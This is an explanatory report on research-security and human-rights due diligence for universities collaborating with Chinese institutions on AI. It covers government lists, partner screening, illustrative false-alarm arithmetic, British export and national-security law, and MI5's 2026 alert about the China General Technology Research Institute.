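# Research security and human-rights due diligence in academic AI collaboration with China

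## What are research security and human-rights due diligence?

Research security covers the measures a country takes to stop a foreign state from taking, steering or using research against its interests. Human-rights due diligence is a continuing process by which an organisation finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm to people's rights linked to its own activity. A university in Britain, the United States or the Netherlands that plans to work with a Chinese laboratory on artificial intelligence (AI) may have reason to do both. Much of the enquiry is the same, since both require the university to know who runs the laboratory, who pays for it and who uses its results. However, research security is concerned with harm to the university's own country, while human-rights due diligence covers harm to people anywhere, which in work with China often means Chinese citizens.

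Governments disagree about what research security covers. In the United States, the National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (2022) defines it as protecting research from misappropriation "to the detriment of national or economic security", from related breaches of research integrity and from foreign government interference. That definition does not mention harm to people in other countries. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) uses a broader definition, which includes the transfer of critical knowledge to foreign armies and intelligence services, foreign pressure that leads students and researchers to censor themselves, and the use of technology to suppress fundamental rights. British bodies mostly use the term "trusted research". *Trusted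 research and innovation*, a page from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, explains this as protecting intellectual property, sensitive research, people and infrastructure from theft, manipulation and exploitation. The Dutch term is "knowledge security".

In practice, all these policies center on partner screening, which means checking who a proposed collaborator is, who owns, funds and supervises it, and what it does with research. The Council's recommendation calls the wider process a risk appraisal and groups the evidence under four headings. A university first considers its own weak points, such as dependence on one source of money. It then considers how sensitive the research field is, what kind of state the partner answers to, and the partner itself, including any military links, its staff's affiliations and its intended end use (what it will finally do with a result, tool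 or dataset). The level of risk depends on how these factors combine, so a partner that would be acceptable for a project on crop disease might not be for one on drone navigation.

Screening is harder in AI because civilian and military science are seldom separate. Dual-use research has both civilian uses and military or repressive ones. For example, software that picks out moving figures in video can help steer a car, guide a weapon or follow a demonstrator. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian science and industry to military development. According to the trade publication Airforce Technology, official references to the policy began in 2007 and China formally adopted it in 2015.

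*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 different organisations. Of the 338 that won two or more, close to three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and some were research institutions without well-documented defence ties. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners still came from the old defence establishment. CSET says it is unclear whether the fusion policy produced this pattern. The data do show that an organisation's civilian status is weak reassurance that it does no military work. They cannot show what share of Chinese laboratories do such work, because they cover only organisations that won contracts.

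The idea of fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication, weighs against such restrictions. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces it to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, which held that the products of such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. American export rules still exempt technology that arises from fundamental research from dual-use controls if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national-security reasons. This generally holds even when a colleague comes from a country of concern. Without the exemption, sharing know-how with a foreign colleague may require a licence. The exemption applies only to export law. Funders can still attach conditions to open research, and a police force can use a published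 face-recognition method just as a phone maker can.

Human-rights due diligence has a separate origin in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which address states and companies. Under *Guiding Principle 17*, as published by Global NAPs, a business should assess its actual and potential effects on rights, act on the findings, track the results and communicate what it has done. This due diligence also covers harm directly linked to the business through its relationships with others, the part most relevant to a university with a foreign partner.

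### Two questions

Every decision about a Chinese partner therefore raises the questions of whether the work harms the home state's security and whether it harms other people's rights. Official checklists often include both within a few lines. *Trusted Research Guidance for Academics*, from the British security body CPNI (now the National Protective Security Authority, NPSA), asks whether research could benefit a hostile state's military and whether it could support "internal surveillance and repression" abroad. *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, asks both questions in nearly the same words.

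A project can pass a research-security test and still fail a human-rights test. Suppose a British linguistics department and a Chinese software company build a program that recognises a minority language in telephone recordings. The company has no military customers, the work needs no export licence, and both sides publish everything. The project does not harm Britain's security, but the company's main customer is a provincial police force, which uses the program to find members of the minority and call them in for questioning.

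Suppose British marine biologists work with a Chinese university that builds submarine-detection equipment for the navy, and together they design underwater microphones that can follow a whale for hundreds of miles. The project fails the security test because the signal processing would help a foreign navy find British submarines. It passes the rights test because the microphones don't record conversations or identify people, and the police have no use for them.

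CPNI's guidance contains a scenario similar to the first case. A university agrees to research facial recognition with an overseas university after a thorough check of the partner's finances and of compliance with export controls. A year later, a newspaper describes the partner's work with its country's military and police on surveillance and the repression of dissent. The details had been public all along, but nobody had asked what the partner did with its research.

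Many collaborations raise neither concern. The same guidance tells academics that most research has no sensitive application and that the hard part is being clear about which areas do.

### Four kinds of rule

Whether a researcher is allowed to do something may depend on four kinds of rule, which carry different consequences for anyone who ignores them.

Some of these documents are advice, with no penalty for ignoring them. NPSA and NCSC's *Trusted Research*, the web page for the British government's campaign on the subject, describes the campaign as "advice and guidance" for researchers, university staff and funders. The EU recommendation is also advice, but it is addressed to governments and the European Commission. ACA's *Adoption of Council recommendation on research security*, a notice from a European higher education association, points out that the recommendation has no binding provisions.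 For universities, the UN principles are advice too, since their text states that they create no new obligations in international law.

A university's own policy binds the people who work there. The University of Cambridge's *Trusted research* makes each researcher responsible for considering the nature of the work and the partnership and for working out the risks. This is a sensible place to start because the researcher knows best what the work could do, but it also leaves the first judgement to the person with the most to gain from going ahead. CPNI suggests that an ethics committee or governance board may be the right body to weigh any concerns.

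Funding conditions bind the recipient of a grant, usually a university, which passes the duties on to its staff. UKRI changed its grant terms in 2021 to require due diligence on collaborations, and added two more conditions in April 2024. In the United States, researchers who apply for federal money must disclose their other sources of support, including foreign ones. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funds must also run a research security programme, according to Stony Brook University's *Relevant Federal Policies and Guidance*. Privately funded projects can fall outside all of these requirements.

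Legal restrictions apply regardless of who funds the research. British export controls cover anyone who transfers listed goods, software or technology abroad, so they apply to individual researchers as well as universities. Another British scheme requires many foreign students and researchers to obtain a certificate before they work in sensitive fields. CPNI warns that breaking such rules can lead to criminal charges. The law can also bind funders. Mayer Brown's briefing mentions a US statute that bars NASA from spending federal funds on cooperation with China or Chinese companies.

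In practice these kinds overlap. British security agencies wrote their guidance as advice, but UKRI took account of it when drawing up its own principles, and Cambridge now warns its staff that UKRI may refuse to fund collaborations that disregard those principles. The American disclosure rules are conditions of funding, but a false statement on a grant application can also bring legal penalties. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists three American universities that paid between about $300,000 and $700,000 each in 2024 over undisclosed foreign funding of their scientists.

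### How policy changed after 2018

For most of the period since 1985, American policy treated the openness of university science as a strength. The change first appeared in the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2018 for the 2019 financial year. To guard against undue foreign influence and unwanted transfers of technology, Section 1286 of that act directs the Pentagon to work with universities that do defence research. It is also the basis for the Section 1286 list, which names foreign institutions judged to threaten the security of that research.

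Britain followed with its own guidance, the original Trusted Research material, which the University of Bath dates to 2019. According to NPSA and NCSC, Britain's joint work with China grew by 34.7% from 2018 to 2021, compared with 8.2% for the United States and 8.9% for Germany. The early warnings evidently did not stop this growth, though the figures don't measure how much of it was sensitive.

On 14 January 2021, in its last week, the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which set policy for protecting all government-supported research. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and published guidance for implementing it a year later. In the foreword to that guidance, Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, wrote that China's government, among others, was working hard to acquire advanced American technology illicitly. He also warned that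 if the response drove away foreign talent or fed xenophobia against Asian Americans, the United States would have done itself more damage than any adversary could.

The European Union developed its own policies over the same years. The Commission set out a new strategy for international research in May 2021 and published a working document on foreign interference in January 2022, and the Council's recommendation followed in May 2024. The American documents name China, but under the recommendation, policies should be "country-agnostic" and aim to manage risk rather than avoid it. Still, its warning signs about a partner's country include "an aggressive civil-military fusion strategy", a phrase that strongly suggests China.

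The pressure has since increased. A March 2026 briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown describes new limits on National Science Foundation awards to people and institutions tied to "malign" foreign talent programmes, a new federal portal for reporting foreign gifts and contracts, and bills in Congress that would cut funding for fundamental research with many Chinese universities. The firm believes the old protection for open research still stands but may be narrowing.

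On 30 September 2026, the British security service MI5 issued an espionage alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, part of a state-owned conglomerate. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reported MI5's view that the institute had very strong ties to Chinese intelligence and that more than 100 academics linked to British institutions had unknowingly contributed to projects it funded. AI was among the research topics, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The alert also warned universities that they risked prosecution if the work continued (Jones, 2026, *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder*). China called the accusation "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*).

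A month later, Members of Parliament made the opposite complaint. They judged that the British system "lacks agility and speed" and that cautious universities were therefore giving up potentially valuable work, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). They thought a better-resourced system would let universities build links with China without compromising national security.

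### Joint AI safety projects

A joint AI safety project is technical work shared across borders to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm by accident or misuse. Two laboratories might design a common test for whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or compare ways of keeping an AI agent from acting against its instructions. Scientists in China and the West have reason to want such projects because both sides build powerful models, people use those models far from where they were made, and a failure on one side could do damage on the other. Both sides can also more easily trust a test they helped design. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were among those who signed a joint statement calling for coordinated global action on AI safety research.

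## How does a university find out whether a partner serves the military or the police?

Before a joint AI safety project can start, the university has to find out who else the Chinese partner works for. Papers and conference talks seldom reveal this. Partner screening is meant to find out, mostly from public records. The screener identifies the exact organisation, looks for its other names and parent bodies, and checks them all against government lists. The screener then looks into its owners, supervisors and funders, the individual researchers, and what they intend to do with the results. Finally, the university accepts the project, sets conditions or refuses.

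The Government of Canada's *Conducting Open Source Due Diligence for Safeguarding Research Partnerships*, a voluntary manual for university staff, advises them to write down what they already know, turn the gaps into questions and match each question to a source that could contain the answer. It warns that a single finding seldom means much. Most findings have an ordinary explanation, so concern should be based on several together.

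### Names and parent bodies

The screener needs the organisation's full legal name in Chinese characters, because English names are unreliable even in official documents. The Department of War's current Section 1286 list, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, misspells Xi'an Jiaotong University as "Xi'an Jiatong" and Hangzhou Dianzi University as "Hangzhao Dianzi", so an exact search for the correct spelling finds neither. The list's Chinese column also contains errors. For example, it gives the Chinese phrase for "institution code" in place of the Air Force Command College's name.

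Translation can also hide what a laboratory does. In *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Joske (2019) found that many defence laboratories on civilian campuses drop "defence" from their English names, leaving only "national key laboratory". The education ministry's defence laboratories are often labelled only "B-category". According to ASPI's profile *Peking University*, one of the university's four major defence laboratories has this label in its Chinese name but not in its English name, Key Laboratory of Microelectronic Devices and Circuits.

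Organisations also change their names. *The 2025 expansion* (2025), a regularly updated ASPI page, records that in June 2026 the Zhuhai campus of the Beijing Institute of Technology, a leading defence university, became the University of Southern Guangdong. A search under the new name alone would miss the campus's history.

A partner's parent body can also show a link to the military. Joske describes a Beijing research centre for high-pressure science that works in English and advertises "science without borders". Its English website did not mention that it belonged to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. In 2012 the US government put the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China on the Entity List as an alias of the same academy.

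### What each list means

After settling the names, the screener checks them against the lists. The University of California, San Francisco reminds its researchers that American agencies drew up their lists under different laws and for different purposes, so the restrictions differ. If a name matches, somebody therefore has to determine what that particular list legally restricts for the project. Research funders also use several of the lists for their own bans.

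The Entity List is an export-control tool that the Commerce Department keeps under a 2018 law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites that law as authority to list foreign persons that threaten American national security and foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send a listed body goods, software or technology that the rules cover. The rules extend to re-exports, so a British laboratory may need an American licence to pass on American equipment. Fundamental research remains exempt, so a listing does not forbid an open joint paper. Berkeley Lab's *Researcher Reference Guide*, written for staff of an American national laboratory, warns that research collaboration with restricted entities outside this exemption breaks export law.

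The Section 1260H list names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Section 1260H itself only requires the Pentagon to publish the names. Other laws added consequences for the listed companies. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with them from 30 June 2026, and that a ban on indirect contracting follows a year later.

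The June 2026 version of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has 188 entries. The Pentagon's reasons for listing them, published in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), vary widely. The software company Qihoo 360 is listed partly for its ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Alibaba is listed for an affiliation with the industry ministry and an indirect affiliation with the agency that oversees state-owned companies. The carmaker BYD is listed partly for its link to a military-civil fusion zone. A screener can learn more from the stated reason than from the label "military company". The list also cannot include a Chinese company that does no business in the United States, even if that company sells to the army.

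The Pentagon uses the Section 1286 list to protect its own research. The current list has 130 universities and research institutes, including dozens of military academies as well as large general universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. From the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution or its employees, or that uses the institution's equipment. The list does not bind a British laboratory that takes no American money, but it shows which institutions the Pentagon distrusts.

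Canada's list of named research organisations has a narrower legal effect. Since May 2024, under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), federal funders have refused to fund research that advances a sensitive technology if any researcher on the project is currently affiliated with a listed organisation or receives funding or in-kind support from one. The policy does not cover research that only uses an existing technology. The department says the list is not exhaustive and tells researchers to keep checking partners that are not on it.

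ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker has no legal force, because ASPI is a think tank. The tracker began in 2019 with money from the US State Department and now covers more than 200 organisations. ASPI rates most of them from low to very high risk according to how close they are to the military and security services, based on evidence such as defence laboratories, supervising agencies and past espionage cases. It updates the database monthly, and in September 2026 it added 16 unrated institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau. Most of the database is now behind a paywall, but ASPI's *Frequently asked questions* gives free profiles of Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University.

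ASPI says that the tracker is not a blacklist. It gives the example of a small college looking for a summer language programme, for which a partner's defence ties pose less risk than they do for a large research university. Some of the evidence is hard to check because important Chinese government and university web pages disappeared after the tracker's 2019 launch. In some cases, ASPI's footnotes are the only remaining public record of a university's security clearance.

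The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Canadian officials had to prepare an explanation for why the Wuhan Institute of Virology was on an American sanctions list but not on Canada's. They said that the American listing concerned a separate issue and that public-health rules would already regulate such work tightly (Government of Canada, 2024). An organisation's absence from one list is therefore not evidence that another government has cleared it.

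The American lists are also a better guide to military ties than to police ties, so a university checking for police ties needs other sources. The Section 1286 list includes the University of International Relations, which the Ministry of State Security runs, but none of the universities of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The Pentagon put CloudWalk, a face-recognition company, on the Section 1260H list, citing indirect state ownership and a government award for promising small firms. It did not mention police use of the company's products among its reasons.

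This information goes out of date quickly. UCSF's *DoD Research Security Requirements* warns researchers against relying on a previously downloaded copy of the Section 1286 list. Berkeley Lab uses software that rechecks past searches whenever a list changes and emails whoever ran them. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *NSF guidance on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* counts twelve US federal lists that matter to one funder alone, and says that academics should not have to check them all without help.

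### Owners, funders and people

For a company, the Canadian manual suggests searching corporate records for shareholders, parents and subsidiaries, patent databases for the eventual owners of inventions, and press releases for government or military contracts. A Chinese public university has supervising agencies instead of shareholders. Joske counted 101 agreements since 1999 under which China's defence-industry agency, SASTIND, or its predecessor helped build up 61 universities. By November 2017 more than 150 universities held credentials for classified weapons work.

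A defence agreement or a security credential is a poor test by itself, since so many universities have one. A better test is the amount of defence work a university does, measured by how many defence laboratories it has, how much of its research budget goes to them and how many of its graduates join weapons makers.

Screeners need to search for police links separately from military ones. Joske found that the Ministry of Public Security supports computer science and AI research for policing through joint laboratories at several universities. He argues that it is nearly impossible to separate legitimate uses of that research from illegitimate ones because the ministry helps repress minorities and dissidents. Sometimes the link is through one person. The dean of computer science at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, for example, ran a company that supplied video surveillance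 to the authorities in Xinjiang. A screener would be more likely to find that link by searching company records for the dean's name than by checking the university.

Screening also covers individual researchers' current posts, their recent co-authors and the funders they acknowledge. Berkeley Lab recommends checking every expected co-author in a country of risk before agreeing to appear on a paper, and reading the acknowledgements in a collaborator's recent work. Money from outside the established science funders is a reason to ask more questions.

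Universities can most easily wrong someone when they screen individual researchers. Many Chinese researchers share the same romanised name, and appearing together on a paper with forty authors is weak evidence of a link between any two of them. The Canadian manual warns against invading people's privacy and drawing sweeping conclusions from thin evidence. Governments also treat past ties differently. Canada's grant policy ignores former affiliations, so it does not exclude a student who has left a listed university and has no duty to return, while Berkeley Lab tells its staff that past collaborations may affect their funding.

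### End use and the decision

Records show what a partner has done, but the university has to ask about its plans. The University of California's *Research Security Review Criteria* tells reviewers to identify what of value passes to the foreign party and what its ultimate purpose is. For an AI project, that means asking who will run the code, who will see unpublished data and whether any other body has a right to the results. The Canadian manual describes this as a discussion about shared aims and cautions against turning it into an interrogation. The answers are useful partly because the university can compare them with the records. If a partner says it has no other sponsors but its papers list two in their acknowledgements, the discrepancy gives the screener a better lead than most databases could.

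A project with some risk may still go ahead. The university can confine it to work meant for publication, keep visitors away from sensitive laboratories or leave out the part with the clearest military use. Joske recommends contracts that let a university withdraw if the research moves towards a military end use. Such conditions help only if the university can tell whether the partner is meeting them. The University of California advises its campuses to record who did the review, how they did it and what they decided, and to repeat the review when the project changes substantially.

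Joske's report describes how the University of Technology Sydney agreed to a joint centre with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics that was originally to provide up to A$20 million over five years. After Australia's defence department raised concerns, the university reportedly dropped three joint projects, but the partnership continued after a review in 2019. Commentators worried separately that research with CETC on video analysis for "public security" could contribute to abuses in Xinjiang.

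### Hard cases

A civilian university may have a single defence laboratory. The Pentagon sometimes puts only the laboratory on its Section 1286 list, as it has at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Central South University and Shenzhen University, while ASPI rates the whole institution. Peking University is not on the Pentagon's list, but ASPI rates it high risk because of its defence laboratories, its secret-level clearance and its links to the nuclear weapons programme, though just over 4% of its undergraduates who found jobs in 2023 went into the defence sector.

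At a university with defence laboratories, an epidemiologist may never meet anyone who works in them, but a chip designer may share their equipment and students. It therefore makes sense to screen the department and the person, and to ask whether the collaborator has a post in a defence laboratory, uses its facilities or takes its money. The answers will not always be conclusive. ASPI records that Peking University's laboratory for machine perception, a branch of AI, does dual-use research, but cannot say whether it is a dedicated defence laboratory.

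A university is presumed to serve the military if it is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven answer to China's industry ministry and are on the Section 1286 list. Joske reported that Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52% of its 2018 research budget on defence and Beihang roughly 60%, and that just under 30% of the group's employed graduates joined the defence research sector.

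He thinks "defence universities" is a more accurate name for them than "civilian universities". The figures also imply that much of their research has no military purpose. But outsiders can hardly verify which research is military at an institution with top-secret clearance, so refusing to collaborate is the reasonable default for any dual-use topic.

A check that stops at the employer on a researcher's home page can miss a second appointment. Suppose a professor works mainly at an unlisted university and spends one day a week at Beihang. Canada's policy would treat the professor as affiliated with a listed institution, because it counts every organisation where a person is employed, holds an appointment or conducts research. The Pentagon's funding ban covers employees of listed institutions, and the Pentagon also warns researchers about anyone affiliated with one. A university should ask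 for a complete list of current posts, including unpaid ones, and compare it with the affiliations on the person's Chinese-language papers. Honest omissions are easy to correct at this stage, but some researchers hide their affiliations deliberately. Joske cites earlier ASPI research which found that the Chinese military sent more than 2,500 scientists to foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, some of them under civilian cover.

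The legal treatment of unlisted subsidiaries of companies on the US Entity List may soon change. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule, since suspended for one year, extending Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed bodies together own at least 50%. If one listed company held 30% of a laboratory's parent and another held 25%, their combined 55% would bring the parent under the restrictions, even if it was not itself listed. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not determine its share would have to seek a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

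The bureau suspended the rule that November and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that, during the suspension, the restrictions apply only to the listed bodies and to parts without a separate legal identity, such as branches. A university that signs a three-year agreement in December 2026 would still do well to find out the shareholdings, because the security concern is the same whether or not the rule is in force. The search can take a long time because, according to ASPI, nobody has publicly catalogued the hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries of China's twelve defence conglomerates.

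A funder can also stay hidden behind a partner, as MI5's September 2026 alert showed. The contract may name a university or foundation that passes on somebody else's money, so the university checking the partner should ask where the money started and who receives the progress reports. Even an openly named funder may have an unexpected motive. In 2013 a Chinese academy that builds space rockets and intercontinental missiles set up a research programme on artificial hearts with a German and a Swiss university. Joske quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that the technology closely resembles missile control.

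### False alarms and misses

Screening flags some harmless partners and misses some risky ones. The share of flagged partners that are actually risky depends heavily on how common risky partners are. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a university screens 1,000 proposed partners, and 20 of them do undisclosed work for the military or the police. Five of the 20 have left no public trace of that work, and the screening catches 12 of the other 15. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless partners because of a shared name, an old co-author or a defence laboratory elsewhere on their campus.

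| Illustrative figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the military or police | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Does not | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 flagged partners are risky, or about 11%. If the university refused everyone it flagged, it would turn away about eight harmless partners for each risky one. In general, the share of flagged partners that are risky is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of all partners that are risky (here 0.02), *s* the proportion of risky partners that the screening flags (0.6) and *f* the proportion of harmless partners that it flags (0.1).

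A second review reduces false alarms. Suppose staff who read Chinese check the 110 files, correctly clearing 88 harmless partners and mistakenly clearing 2 risky ones. Of the 20 files left, 10 involve risky partners, but the number of risky partners missed rises from 8 to 10.

The university could instead flag more partners at the start. If it flagged 30% of harmless partners in order to catch 14 of the 15 risky ones with a public record, it would flag 308 partners in total, fewer than 5% of them risky. It would still miss the five risky partners with no public record. Searching the same records more thoroughly cannot find those five, so the university needs new information from the partner itself or from a government that knows more.

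The results change in a field such as drone navigation, where 200 of 1,000 partners might be risky. At the same error rates, the screening flags 120 risky partners and 80 harmless ones, so 60% of its flags are correct. But it misses the other 80 risky partners, who are among the 800 it does not flag. A partner that passes the screening therefore has a one-in-ten chance of serving the military or the police, compared with less than one in a hundred in the earlier example.

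## What does the UK ask of its universities?

The British government expects universities to screen their own foreign partners, and the university usually makes the final decision. Britain has no public equivalent of the American and Canadian lists of foreign research institutions. Universities instead have guidance from the security agencies, an official advice team and a set of laws. Each law covers one part of a project, such as a visiting researcher, a file sent abroad or a patent licence. MI5's public alert of September 2026 departed from this practice.

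### Trusted Research

Two agencies issue the Trusted Research guidance. NPSA (formerly CPNI), part of MI5, advises organisations on physical and personnel security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The guidance first appeared at the 2019 conference of Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors, according to *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), an article on the higher-education news site Wonkhe. NPSA considers the guidance most relevant to science and engineering, dual-use and emerging technologies, and research with commercial value, which together cover nearly all technical work on AI.

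Academics should first ask whether the research has a military use, whether it needs an export licence, whether it involves personal data and whether anyone could patent or sell the result. They should then find out what is publicly known about the partner and how much influence the state has over it. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so a Chinese professor who does not want to help the intelligence services may be unable to refuse.

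The guidance also recommends that, during a project, sensitive research be kept separate from joint work, both physically and on the computer network, and that visitors have access only to what they need. Academics should also consider conflicts with existing sponsors. A company that funds a laboratory's chip design work, for example, may object if a competitor's researchers use the same servers.

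CPNI warns that states with different democratic and ethical values from Britain's may misuse joint research, but it does not tell universities to avoid partners in those states. It says academics should consider whether the work could support repression and whether the association could damage the university's reputation. The guidance sets no level of risk at which a project should stop, so two universities could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same face-recognition company.

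Separate guidance for senior leaders covers governance, including who in the university is responsible for these risks. NPSA also publishes an evaluation framework that a university can use to look for gaps between its own arrangements and what the agency considers good practice. Because the university assesses itself, a good result is weaker evidence than one from an outside audit.

All of this is advice. NPSA cannot stop a project or fine a university for ignoring the advice, so any penalty has to come from a funder or under one of the laws described below.

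### Export controls

British export controls require a licence to send abroad any item on the government's military or dual-use lists. Sending includes emailing a design or giving a colleague in Shanghai access to a shared folder. The lists describe items by their technical features, for example particular kinds of sonar, sensor or encryption equipment. A general machine-learning method is seldom listed, but software that uses the method to guide a missile may well be.

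Unlisted items can still need a licence because of their end use. An exporter who knows or suspects that an item will contribute to weapons of mass destruction has to apply for a licence. In May 2022 Britain also extended its military end-use controls to China, which lets the government require a licence for an unlisted item that it believes may have a military end use there.

Britain's export controls exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical aim. This research exemption is narrower than the American one for fundamental research, which depends largely on whether the researchers intend to publish. If an applied AI project in Britain involves listed technology, the team may therefore need a licence to share it with a Chinese colleague before publication, even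 if they plan to publish everything. Deliberately evading the controls carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

### Foreign researchers in Britain

The Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign nationals to get a certificate before they study or do research in Britain in subjects that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them or advanced conventional weapons. The scheme began in 2007 with postgraduate students, and the government extended it to researchers in May 2021. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt, but Chinese citizens are not.

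The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) covers computer science and artificial intelligence, so a Chinese doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who joins a British AI laboratory will normally need an ATAS certificate, even if they plan to work on making models safer. Applicants describe their planned research, and officials decide whether it poses a risk. The certificate covers only that research at that university, so a substantial change of topic can require a new application.

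A scientist who stays in Beijing and works with the British team by video call needs no ATAS certificate. The scheme is also meant to stop the spread of weapons technology, so a certificate is poor evidence that the police could not misuse the research.

### Ownership of research

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, put conditions on or block deals that give someone control over a company or asset and might endanger national security. The Act can apply when a university sells a spin-out company. Because assets include intellectual property, it can also apply when a university licenses a patent or signs a research contract that gives the sponsor rights over the results. AI is one of the sensitive areas in which buyers of a large enough stake in a company must notify the government in advance. For assets such as patents and software, notification is voluntary,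 but ministers can still examine a deal after the parties have signed it.

In July 2022 ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to the Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. It was the first deal they had blocked under the Act. The technology processes images within the camera sensor, which makes it fast and saves power, and the government said it could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten British security. A published paper on the same sensor would probably have fallen outside the Act because publication gives nobody control of an asset. The Act is therefore much more useful against commercial deals than against open joint research.

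### Funding conditions

UKRI's grant terms can cover projects that none of these laws would affect, because they apply to the research UKRI funds, whatever the technology. Suppose a British team with a UKRI grant to study how language models summarise news wants to add a Chinese partner. The work involves no listed technology, visiting researcher or sale of rights, but the university must still carry out due diligence on the partner or put its grant at risk.

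### Assisting a foreign intelligence service

The National Security Act 2023 created a more serious risk for individual academics. Section 3 makes it an offence to do something likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service, if the person knows this or "ought reasonably to know" it. The assistance must be for activities in the UK, or for activities elsewhere that harm the UK's safety or interests. Jones notes that the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Section 17 covers obtaining a material benefit from such a service, and a research grant or a paid trip could count as one.

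Under section 3, a prosecutor does not have to show that an academic wanted to help a spy. The section has no exemption for publication, so it applies to open research as well as secret work. But it barely covers harm to people in China. An academic whose software helped the Ministry of State Security find dissidents in Chengdu, without harming British interests, would probably not have committed this offence.

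### The Research Collaboration Advice Team

Academics can't reasonably be expected to master all these rules, and many universities have few specialists. In May 2021 the government announced the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) as a first point of contact for universities with questions about the national security risks of international research. Its advisers help with export controls, cyber security and protecting intellectual property, and can put universities in touch with the relevant part of government.

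RCAT is useful mainly because officials may know things about a partner that are not in public records. For example, a university that has found a defence laboratory on a Chinese partner's campus could ask RCAT how serious a concern it is before deciding whether to sign. RCAT only advises, so a favourable opinion cannot replace an export licence or an ATAS certificate, and an unfavourable one is not a legal ban. The university remains responsible for the decision and may have to justify it without repeating everything officials have told it.

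### MI5's alert of September 2026

MI5's 30 September alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) was the first the agency had independently made public, according to AsiaOne. British officials had usually dealt with these matters through what Wonkhe calls "a quiet word" with university leaders and research managers, which the site concluded had not been effective enough.

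MI5's main claim in the alert is that CGTRI exists primarily to fund academic research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage" (MSS is the Ministry of State Security). On this account, the ministry uses the institute to commission research for Chinese intelligence. *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the alert at length. The more than 100 academics involved worked on AI, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object. AI safety researchers also study steganography.

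Some press reports made these findings sound more definite than they were. Times Higher Education wrote that the academics had contributed unknowingly, but the alert says only that "in some cases" they may not have been aware of CGTRI's funding. It adds that many institutions and academics will have dealt with CGTRI in good faith, without knowing about its ties to the ministry. Academics unaware of the funding might never have heard of CGTRI because the Chinese partner held the grant, while those unaware of the ties might have known the name and taken it for an ordinary state research body. The number of contributors does not show how much any of them helped the ministry.

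MI5 advised universities to immediately review any current or planned collaboration with CGTRI, and academics to establish the ultimate source of funding for any research with Chinese institutions. It told universities to make full use of RCAT and Trusted Research when planning collaborations. It also said that anyone who continued with research that CGTRI ultimately funds should take independent legal advice, particularly about sections 3 and 17 of the National Security Act.

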